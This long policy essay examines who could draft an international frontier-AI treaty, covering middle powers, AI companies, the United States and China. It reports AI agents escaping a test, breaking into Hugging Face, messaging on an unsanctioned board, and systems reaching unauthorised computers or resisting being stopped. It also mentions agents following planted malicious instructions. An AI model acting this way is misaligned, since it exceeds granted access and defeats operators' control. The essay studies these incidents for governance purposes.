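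Støre and Stubb needed only other politicians' agreement, and their text contains the word "mandatory", while the equivalent passage in Macron's text, for which he wanted the companies' signatures, is weaker. It is hard to know whether the companies bargained for the weaker wording or the drafters anticipated their objections. The companies' participation also led to the promise about training and internal use, which governments without their own testers might not have thought to request. A sensible drafter would combine that promise with the testing requirement from Støre and Stubb's text.

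Macron has tried this format before. In November 2018 he launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, backed by about 50 states and by companies including Microsoft and Google. The United States stayed out until November 2021, under a new president, and China and Russia never joined. The text was still useful because companies and governments could cite its principles, but it never became a draft of another agreement, and no treaty followed.

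### Four possible penholders

France has the best record of producing a final text. In December 2015 its foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, presided over the climate conference that adopted the Paris Agreement, and his team wrote the compromise that nearly 200 governments accepted. At the last moment American officials noticed a clause saying that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission targets. That word would have made the targets binding, which might have required the Senate's approval. The French let the secretariat change it to "should" as a technical correction, and the agreement passed.

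That episode took skill, but the method has limits. The change let President Obama join on his own authority, and President Trump has since withdrawn twice the same way. In a frontier-AI treaty, the contested verbs would be the ones that bind the leading developers, so a drafter could not give them up so easily. France has other handicaps. It wants Mistral to succeed, and the Commission negotiates on France's behalf on matters the AI Act covers. Macron's term ends in May 2027, and his successor may care less about the subject.

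Canada comes closest to having drafted an agreement like this before, as one of the three governments that first worked on the IAEA Statute. It also has a safety institute and a testing partnership with Britain. However, Global News reports that Ottawa will invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, a signatory of the Paris Call, so Canada would be writing rules for a company in which it has a large stake. Ottawa also funds the research of Bengio, whose LawZero signed the call as civil society.

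Carney has tried to repair relations with Beijing. He went there in January 2026, shortly before Davos, and agreed to ease tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Trump then threatened Canada with 100% tariffs if it made a trade deal with China. A Canadian penholder would face the same pressure.

Norway has experience leading a treaty from start to finish. As foreign minister, Støre began the talks in Oslo in 2007 that led to the ban on cluster munitions a year later. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. He could repeat the method on frontier AI only without the countries that matter most.

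Norway's less famous work on verification may be more valuable. From 2007 Norwegian and British scientists practised checking that a nuclear warhead had been dismantled without letting the inspectors learn its design. They built an information barrier, a device that measured the object and showed only whether it passed. Testers of frontier models have the same problem when one government must confirm another's result without seeing the dangerous details. Norway has less to offer on AI itself. It has no frontier developer and is not a member of the safety institutes' network. Urke (2026) reported in October, in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*, that the government was still working on an AI safety strategy.

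When Finland was neutral, it was the obvious place for rivals to meet. American and Soviet negotiators opened their first talks on limiting nuclear missiles in Helsinki in 1969, and 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act there in 1975. But Finland joined NATO in 2023, and its main asset now is President Stubb, who gets on well with Trump and remains in office until 2030. Stubb could help the proposed institution more than another ten signatures would by persuading Trump to let American officials discuss it, but there is no public sign that he has done so.

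### What the four could draft

Canada has the most technical capacity of the four, and Norway has rare experience in verification. Their legitimacy is limited because they chose their own partners and no international body has given them a mandate. All four belong to NATO, so China would not regard any of them as neutral. They also have better access to the United States than to China. An American cabinet member came to Macron's meeting, but China, which signed his 2025 statement, is on neither of the 2026 lists.

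They would do best to sponsor a General Assembly resolution that replaces "explore" with an instruction to study the institution and report by a fixed date. Twenty states back the Call for Control and the UN Secretariat is sympathetic to it, so this is achievable even if the United States votes against it.

They could also write the first draft of an article on incidents, using the material in both declarations. At present the Paris signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting. A treaty version might begin like this, with the time limit as an example:

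> Each party shall report a serious control incident to the other parties within 72 hours of learning of it, whether the system was on sale, in internal use or in training. An incident is serious if a system reached computers it had no authorisation to use, or kept operating after its operator tried to stop it.

The 2026 break-ins would all qualify under that definition. Norwegian and Canadian experts could add a method for confirming a report without exposing the weakness the agent exploited. The companies that signed in Paris have already agreed in principle to share such information, so they would find it awkward to oppose the clause. The American and Chinese governments have not, and someone with better access to both would have to present the draft to them.

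## Whether middle powers could draft an agreement without the United States and China

Middle powers could write a whole treaty without waiting for the United States and China, bring it into force and leave it open for both to join later. Some researchers want middle powers to go further and use trade to make the two countries join.

### The case for writing first

Joining a finished treaty is quicker than negotiating one. China and France stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it opened for signature in 1968, and both joined in 1992 without any change to its text. If an AI disaster or a new administration made the United States willing to join an agreement, a finished treaty would be ready for it to sign. But China and France took 24 years to join, and the United States and the Soviet Union, its two strongest parties, had drafted the treaty.

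Middle powers that went ahead would also avoid waiting for two governments that may never start drafting. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, each middle power must govern models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". The risks reach these countries whether or not the United States and China ever agree. The drafters would still have to expect changes, since even the United States and its seven partners had to reopen their draft of the IAEA Statute to bring in other states.

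### What middle powers can withhold

Nobody can make advanced AI chips today without several products that come mainly from middle powers. The market shares below are rough industry estimates.

| Source of leverage | Who holds it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker, with mirrors from Zeiss of Germany | Chipmakers already own many machines, and ASML makes the light source in San Diego |
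| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, with about four fifths of the market in mid-2025 | Micron, an American company, makes most of the rest |
| Photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing chips | Japanese companies, with about 90% of the market | Chipmakers hold stocks and look for substitutes |
| Customers | Microsoft and Alphabet earn about half of their revenue outside the United States | The customers would lose the services |

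Withholding Korean memory would probably have the fastest effect. Each new AI processor needs several stacks of it, so a halt in deliveries would reduce chip production within months. Halting sales of Dutch chipmaking machines would mainly prevent new factories from opening, which would take years to matter. Neither would switch off the chips already in data centres. But the world's stock of AI computing power has recently more than doubled each year, and if that continues, more than half of what companies will have a year from now has yet to be delivered.

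Talent gives middle powers less leverage. According to a count by MacroPolo, an American research group, about a third of the leading AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree outside the United States and China. But many of them work in the United States, and their home governments cannot make them return.

Japan has tried this kind of pressure. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export licensing on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Samsung and SK Hynix kept producing, and Korean companies moved some of their orders to other suppliers. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. The episode suggests that a threat to withhold materials weakens once customers start preparing for it. It also set Japan and South Korea, both listed in the table, against each other.

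MIRI argues that an agreement to halt superintelligence could work without every country joining if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Middle powers don't control these on their own. American companies design most of the chips and run the largest cloud services, and Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, relies on the United States for its defence.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

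A group of researchers published the most ambitious plan for using this leverage in late 2025. Its reasoning comes from their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. They expect that once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest, so its lead would keep growing until it had a "decisive strategic advantage", the power to overcome every other country. They think such a race could end in three ways: one country wins, people lose control of the AI, or a country that is falling behind attacks the leader while it still can.

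Middle powers can't win the AI race themselves. They could side with one of the superpowers and hope that it wins and then respects their sovereignty, a strategy researchers have called the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower must win the race, keep control of the AI it builds and avoid a devastating war in the meantime. If a government gave each of these an even chance and treated them as independent, the strategy would succeed one time in eight. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if the superpower later broke its promises.

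The researchers therefore propose a coalition to pressure other states into a verification system. For that system, they suggest using the articles on chips, training and inspection in the draft by Scher and colleagues. That draft depends on the United States and China, and the coalition is meant to bring them in.

The coalition's first tool is trade. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. They would also agree on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. A non-member would face stricter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation as its research became more dangerous. All members would act together, so that outsiders knew what to expect and could not single out one member for retaliation.

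In extreme cases, members would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right of self-defence. This would probably be the hardest clause to get governments to accept. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments reject wider readings because stronger states could abuse them. The likely targets are also nuclear powers, and many of the likely members are American allies.

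The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. By IMF and UN figures, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have about 30% of world output but only about 9% of the population. Adding India would raise their population share to about 27%. Without India, they would need a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Rich democracies therefore could not bring the agreement into force on their own. India would be the easiest country to add, but it has so far favoured access to AI over limits on it.

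The researchers admit that the plan depends on timing. Economic pressure might work early, but a government that thought superintelligence was within reach might accept any temporary loss to get it. That leaves little time, because the government has to believe in the danger while sanctions can still influence it. The plan also assumes that progress will not level off before AI can automate research. If it did, the race would have no final winner and the case for embargoes would be much weaker, although the researchers see other dangers then, such as mass manipulation.

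### Landmines and nuclear weapons

Middle powers have written weapons treaties without the great powers before. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. States finished the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and a nine-year delay, among other changes. The other delegations refused, and the Americans withdrew. States signed the treaty 14 months after Axworthy's invitation.

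The parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries making them has fallen from over 50 to about a dozen. The United States did not join but has hardly laid any mines since 1991. The treaty doesn't fully explain this restraint, because Washington stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the treaty existed. The treaty has weakened as the threat from Russia, which never joined, has grown. The Biden administration sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty. A ban on frontier AI would face the same strain if a rival outside it pulled ahead.

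The nuclear ban was even quicker to write, with about four weeks of formal talks between March and July 2017. The Netherlands cast the only vote against it and Singapore abstained. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025.

The Ottawa landmine treaty worked as well as it did because its parties had mines to give up. Middle powers have little to give up in frontier AI, since about nine tenths of the world's supercomputing capacity is in the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* estimates that neither Mistral nor Cohere had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, by July 2026. A middle-power ban on training above that threshold would not initially affect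 either company. A middle-power treaty on frontier AI would therefore look much more like the nuclear ban treaty than the landmine treaty.

Middle powers supply parts for AI chips, whereas the parties to the nuclear ban don't supply parts for American or Chinese warheads, so the comparison is imperfect. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how trade rules can press countries to join a treaty. It barred its members from trading certain chemicals with non-members starting in 2000. American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect in 1997. But Washington had helped to write the convention and had already signed it. Trade pressure helped to secure approval of a treaty that two presidents had already backed, which is much easier than persuading a government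 to back one in the first place.

### A Coruña

A summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026 is a more recent test. Middle powers also ran the two earlier summits, in the Netherlands in 2023 and South Korea in 2024. The non-binding declaration from A Coruña had 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and robust testing. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, compared with around 60 at each of the earlier summits. According to RSIS (2026), it was the only one of the three summits' texts that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

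The absence of the United States and China seems to have discouraged some other governments. Several delegates said that tension between the United States and Europe made their governments reluctant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some disliked endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma", because each wants limits but fears being the only one to keep them.

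More states signed later, and by July Spain's foreign ministry listed 45 in its *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The signatories include the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which together hold most of the industrial leverage described above, but not India, Brazil or South Africa. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the middle powers should continue, always inviting the United States and China but not worrying about how much they take part. That is good advice for sharing methods among armed forces, which was their concern, but a treaty limiting frontier developers would gain much less from a meeting that the developers' governments ignored.

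### Retaliation, dependence and disagreement

American retaliation is the most immediate danger. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, put tariffs on semiconductors or use its security ties to discourage members. The paper cites a draft State Department letter, which Reuters saw in August, to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft says that members of Pax Silica may not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's WAICO, but the wording could also cover a middle-power treaty. It is not publicly known whether the letter was sent.

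The United States is organising the countries with the most leverage. On 15 November, Japan, South Korea, Britain, India, Singapore and four other partners signed the San Francisco Declaration with it. In the text carried by Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies on sensitive technologies. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) relayed a report that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission would sign a week later. Signing does not bar these governments from a separate treaty, but they would find it awkward to join an embargo against the United States, which leads the group.

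China can retaliate too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant within days, European carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended their order after about seven weeks. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, so a fight over AI might provoke harsher retaliation.

Brookings recommends stockpiles, more varied suppliers and joint purchasing so that a coalition could withstand such pressure. It advises against using machines and memory as threats, because this would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. The proposal to stop superintelligence relies on members sharing the cost of retaliation, but Washington could still offer one member a private deal to leave. One of the proposal's researchers conceded that the first version did not address this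 and suggested heavy penalties for defectors, though these might also make governments more reluctant to join.

Members would also lose access to the models they depend on. Restrictions on imported AI services would hit their own companies first, and Washington could respond with another cutoff like the one in June. Anton Leicht, in an interview reported by Reed, said middle powers would do better to make themselves useful to American supply chains than to close their markets to American models. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race they can win is to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies, and a government persuaded by this would not vote for import restrictions.

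In a reply to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes that middle powers pool their control of key supplies and bargain for access to frontier models. A government could support that without believing in superintelligence. But a coalition bargaining for access would find it hard to ask for limits at the same time, since an American negotiator could offer access in exchange for dropping the demand for limits.

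The biggest obstacle may be that middle powers want different things. According to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, claimed in July that they have no coherent basis for alignment. He had an interest in saying so, but ECFR, which wants them to cooperate, also finds that most, including Japan and India, are uninterested in joint regulation and prefer innovation. Domestic law also suggests limited interest in regulation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* finds that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions it covers are in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) adds that staying non-aligned between the United States and China is increasingly difficult, because states depend on both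 for trade, technology and finance.

Supporters of a coalition made a similar point in June, at a private discussion in the British High Commission in Ottawa. One AI policy adviser said that if Prime Minister Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the "right chips" to make such a demand. The adviser concluded that middle powers should build a coalition first. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* does not name the speakers, so it is evidence of what experts think, not of Canadian policy. Another participant said that staff at several American AI companies wanted middle powers to step in because they didn't trust their own government. That same week, at the G7 summit, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

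Middle powers would need bargaining strength from the start to negotiate a pause. They would need less for rules on testing and incident reports, because a government can impose these on any company that sells in its market. Drafting such rules would also help build the coalition, since governments that have agreed on one standard at least learn which of them will keep it.

### What middle powers could draft alone

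Middle powers have good testers, chiefly in Britain and Singapore, but they depend on American companies for early access to the strongest models. To be seen as legitimate, the coalition would need India or several other large developing countries to join, since a group of only rich democracies would look exclusive. Its neutrality would also be doubtful because so many likely members belong to Pax Silica. Drafting without the United States and China would mean giving up access to them, and sanctions would make that access harder to get later.

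Middle powers could still write a useful agreement if they divided it into two parts. Chapters on testing, incident reports and whistleblower protection would bind members as soon as a modest number had ratified, and would apply to any developer selling in their markets. A chapter on training limits would take effect only when both the United States and China had joined, and those two countries would negotiate the numerical limits. Members would not have to limit their own training before the two powers did, and the two powers could join without accepting limits that others had chosen.

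## AI companies since 2023: knowledge, access and conflict of interest

Negotiators setting numerical limits on AI training will have to ask the companies that do the training what the numbers mean. The leading developers can describe their own models better than any government, but they would also bear the burden of the rules.

### What developers know

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much outsiders miss. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 95% of the roughly 1,200 agents that escaped in OpenAI's test ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. Investigators needed OpenAI's records to reconstruct what the agents had done.

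Developers also know which data and rewards they used in training and which tests a model failed before release. The UN's scientific panel suspects that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, so a drafter who wants to regulate those methods needs this information. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, and no company sees its rivals' logs.

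The most valuable knowledge companies could bring to a treaty may be which limits a laboratory can obey. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, for example, it bars that model from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, so that people have time to study it before it helps build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Diplomats drafting such a rule might not think to exempt safety research, and only a company that has followed one can tell them which projects the rule stopped.

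Outside evaluators could pass on some of this knowledge. Anthropic promised to give them desks, badges, laptops and roughly the same permissions as its internal risk teams, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. So far the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access because they want to protect their intellectual property, according to the blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They would object to giving treaty inspectors such access for the same reason. If evaluators did get full access, treaty drafters could question them and would depend less on the companies.

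### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, setting thresholds above which it would consider a model's risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. Such a promise is unusual, but each company chose its own thresholds.

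In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, several of which had appeared in the last days before the summit. The eight signatories not counted included Mistral and all three from China. xAI, Elon Musk's company, published only a draft. It missed its own date for finishing it and released a final version in August. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without full safety information. Google said it was meeting them.

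So most of the signatories published their plans, but the publication dates don't show whether any of them would stop a profitable model. The commitments had no common threshold and no one to check them. As the Paris summit ended, Anthropic itself wrote that governments needed to enforce the transparency of such plans. Deccan Herald reported that Max Tegmark wanted the summit to turn the promises into requirements to test systems before release and share the results. The summit did not do so.

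### "Pacing the Frontier"

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz (2026)). On 28 July employees of several companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early copy has 1,171 names, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

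The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They argued that slowing down alone was too risky for any company or country. They proposed no threshold or institution, so a treaty drafter can take little from the text except evidence that senior staff at rival companies share the worry.

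It was also less independent of management than an employee letter usually is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments", as far as they could verify compliance. He did not want training to stop.

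The global step is the least developed and the most awkward for a treaty. Amodei called a worldwide agreement to pause "unlikely" and wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes this step as safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". This makes sense as American policy, since a country with a lead can slow down a little and stay ahead, but a Chinese negotiator would see an offer to make the present ranking permanent. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* attacked the essay as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

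Other executives supported the plan to different degrees. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but needed more detail, and he linked it to his company's proposal for an industry-wide standards body (Yeni Şafak, *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*). Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding them back would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which agents carried out during a test. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, has opposed Amodei all year on China and open models (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

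The companies have acted differently since then. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and has paused general releases of new frontier models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Who signs what

The table compares three voluntary texts. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act.

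| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, August 2025 | Paris Call, first signatories, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No |

The other six companies on the first list for the Paris Call were Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Google's absence is weak evidence of its view of testing, since it had accepted the EU's code, which is more detailed and tied to a law. Meta refused both, rejecting the code because of legal uncertainty.

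No Chinese developer signed in Paris, but some signed the Seoul text. Zhipu signed it although China's government did not join the ministers' statement at the same summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, also signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised safety testing and more transparency, but not thresholds at which they would stop. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in his own name (Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*).

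In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed in Seoul, the United States put the company on its export blacklist, which gave companies no added incentive to sign such commitments.

### How a company could bend the text

A company that helps to choose a threshold can set it just above its own models. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to a document that *Time* published in June 2023, while Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a revenue threshold, putting their main duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei presents this cut-off as protection for smaller companies, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute how much it protects them. A revenue threshold in a treaty would miss a state-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

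A company can also propose rules that burden its rivals more than itself. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tighter controls on chips for China and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Both might reduce real dangers, but they would also slow Anthropic's competitors, and a reader of a draft clause could not tell which purpose came first. A mandatory wait of two or three months could likewise help whichever company is ahead when it begins, because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

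The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that such rules would crush newcomers who cannot pay for compliance. This criticism is stronger for broad licensing than for rules that apply only to the largest developers. The opinion piece also claims that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is right, Accenture would have a large financial reason to please Anthropic, so a treaty should pay evaluators from a common fund.

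Companies can use voluntary commitments to avoid legislation. In November 2023, after lobbying by Mistral and others, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for general-purpose models in place of binding duties in the AI Act. The EU adopted binding duties anyway. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, by contrast, has recently asked Congress for a law that would bind his own company, and he wants states to be allowed to go further. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some readers also call his September essay marketing for Anthropic's planned share offering. But delaying a model is an expensive form of marketing, and his proposals are easier to judge clause by clause than by guessing at his motives.

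Even sincere companies could not simply write the limits together, because American competitors who agree to restrict output can break the Sherman Act whatever their reasons. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court might treat a pact to slow development as such an agreement. It considers joint safety research legally much safer if each company still sets its own timetable. Companies therefore need governments to write the limits, and American law generally lets them ask a government to impose a rule that they could not agree on among themselves.

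### Rules that nobody can follow

Leaving the companies out would also produce bad rules. The June directive on foreign users of Anthropic's models, for example, assumed that the company could check users' nationality, which it could not. A treaty that counts the computation in a single "training run" could make a similar mistake if developers can split the work into several runs. The engineers who know how to get round that definition can also help to fix it, so drafters need their advice and someone independent to check it.

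Chemical companies were once in a similar position in treaty talks. Governments spent the 1980s negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva. Ordinary plants handle ingredients that can be used to make nerve agents, so inspectors would have to enter private factories, and the owners feared losing trade secrets. In September 1989 Australia brought governments and industry representatives together in Canberra, where the industry declared its support for a ban. Around that time several governments ran trial inspections at working plants.

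The final text shows why this practical knowledge mattered. During a challenge inspection, a plant may cover sensitive equipment or put away unrelated papers, but it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. AI laboratories would need similar rules to protect model weights.

Diplomats controlled the drafting throughout. Adolf von Wagner of Germany chaired the final stage and produced the compromise text, which the negotiators completed in September 1992. Governments signed it in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997.

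The precedent makes AI companies' advice look more trustworthy than it should. Chemical manufacturers made their money from fertiliser, plastics and medicines, so they had to accept inspections and paperwork under the chemical weapons ban but lost almost nothing they sold. OpenAI and Anthropic would be advising on limits to their main product, so their advice deserves more suspicion.

### What companies could draft

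AI companies have more technical capacity than any other candidate, but no state has given them a mandate, and they have conflicts of interest. Every developer has rivals it would like to see restrained, and Anthropic wrote in *2028* (2026) that it is essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. American executives have spoken at the Security Council and have access to the White House, and Chinese companies have their own channels to Beijing, but no company could represent both sides.

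AI companies should advise the drafters but not co-write the agreement, because drafters can reject advice, while a co-author can withhold its signature until the wording is softened. The EU's code is a useful model. Independent experts wrote it, companies and others commented on the drafts, and companies decided whether to sign only once the text was finished, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025) and the Commission's account. Campaigners complained that the leading developers still had privileged access to the writers, so a treaty's drafters should publish every company's comments.

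For each proposed threshold, a company should have to state which of its models, including unreleased ones, would cross it. A safety institute could then check the answer. American and Chinese developers should get the same questions and host trial inspections before governments settle the technical annex.

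## The United States since 2023, and the prospect of a joint draft with China

The US government has authority over most of the companies whose advice treaty drafters would need, and no other government can offer to limit the leading models. In 2023 and 2024 the United States used this position to write international texts on AI. Since January 2025 it has turned down most of the texts written by others, while talking directly to China.

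### A penholder that changed its mind

The Biden administration drafted two texts that many governments accepted. In February 2023 the State Department published a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which American diplomats had spent months negotiating. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored the resolution, and it passed without a vote. It encourages "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but it is not binding and does not cover military uses.

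An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report safety test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That November the United States took part in the Bletchley summit, and a year later it hosted the launch of the international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

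The United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025 and voted against the UN's scientific panel a year later. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected global control of AI, which he now calls "super intelligence" or SI. The phrase "a globalist scheme of control" also appears in a post by his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. She adds that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, which is awkward for Britain because it is planning its AI initiative around the G20.

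The administration did sign the voluntary New Delhi declaration, and its technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea in autumn 2025 included cooperation between AI testers. It seems to prefer voluntary agreements and negotiating with one government at a time. That may be why its talks with China have gone further than anything it has done at the UN.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, a week after the UN speech, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for AI risks. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no law enforces it.

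The auditors are the part of the accord that a treaty drafter could use, because their reports could give international inspectors a starting point. An American negotiator could also ask Beijing to require Chinese developers to undergo the same audits. But the accord's usefulness depends on what the auditors may see and publish, and a company that ignores a critical audit breaks no law.

### Capacity and willingness

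The United States has more technical capacity than any other state. It has most of the computing power and a testing centre that can examine unreleased American models as well as open Chinese ones. In September 2025 the centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The tests may well be sound, but a Chinese official would reasonably hesitate to accept an annex drafted by an office whose minister uses its findings this way.

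Some allies and executives still want Washington to lead. Carney reportedly accepted in June that the United States could lead an AI coalition, and Amodei wants democracies to agree on standards before they approach China. They have a point, since only the United States can bind these companies. The IAEA Statute also began with the United States and its friends, but Eisenhower wanted the agency he proposed. After the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. This is softer than his September position that AI should stay as it is, but still a long way from sponsoring a treaty.

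### From Woodside to Shenzhen

The two governments first agreed to discuss AI when Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Carnegie noted at the time that the American account of the meeting referred to addressing the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese account was vaguer and listed AI with subjects such as counter-narcotics. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but produced no joint text, and no second round followed under Biden.

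In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It defines no terms and provides no way to verify compliance, but it is the clearest limit on AI that the two governments have put in writing.

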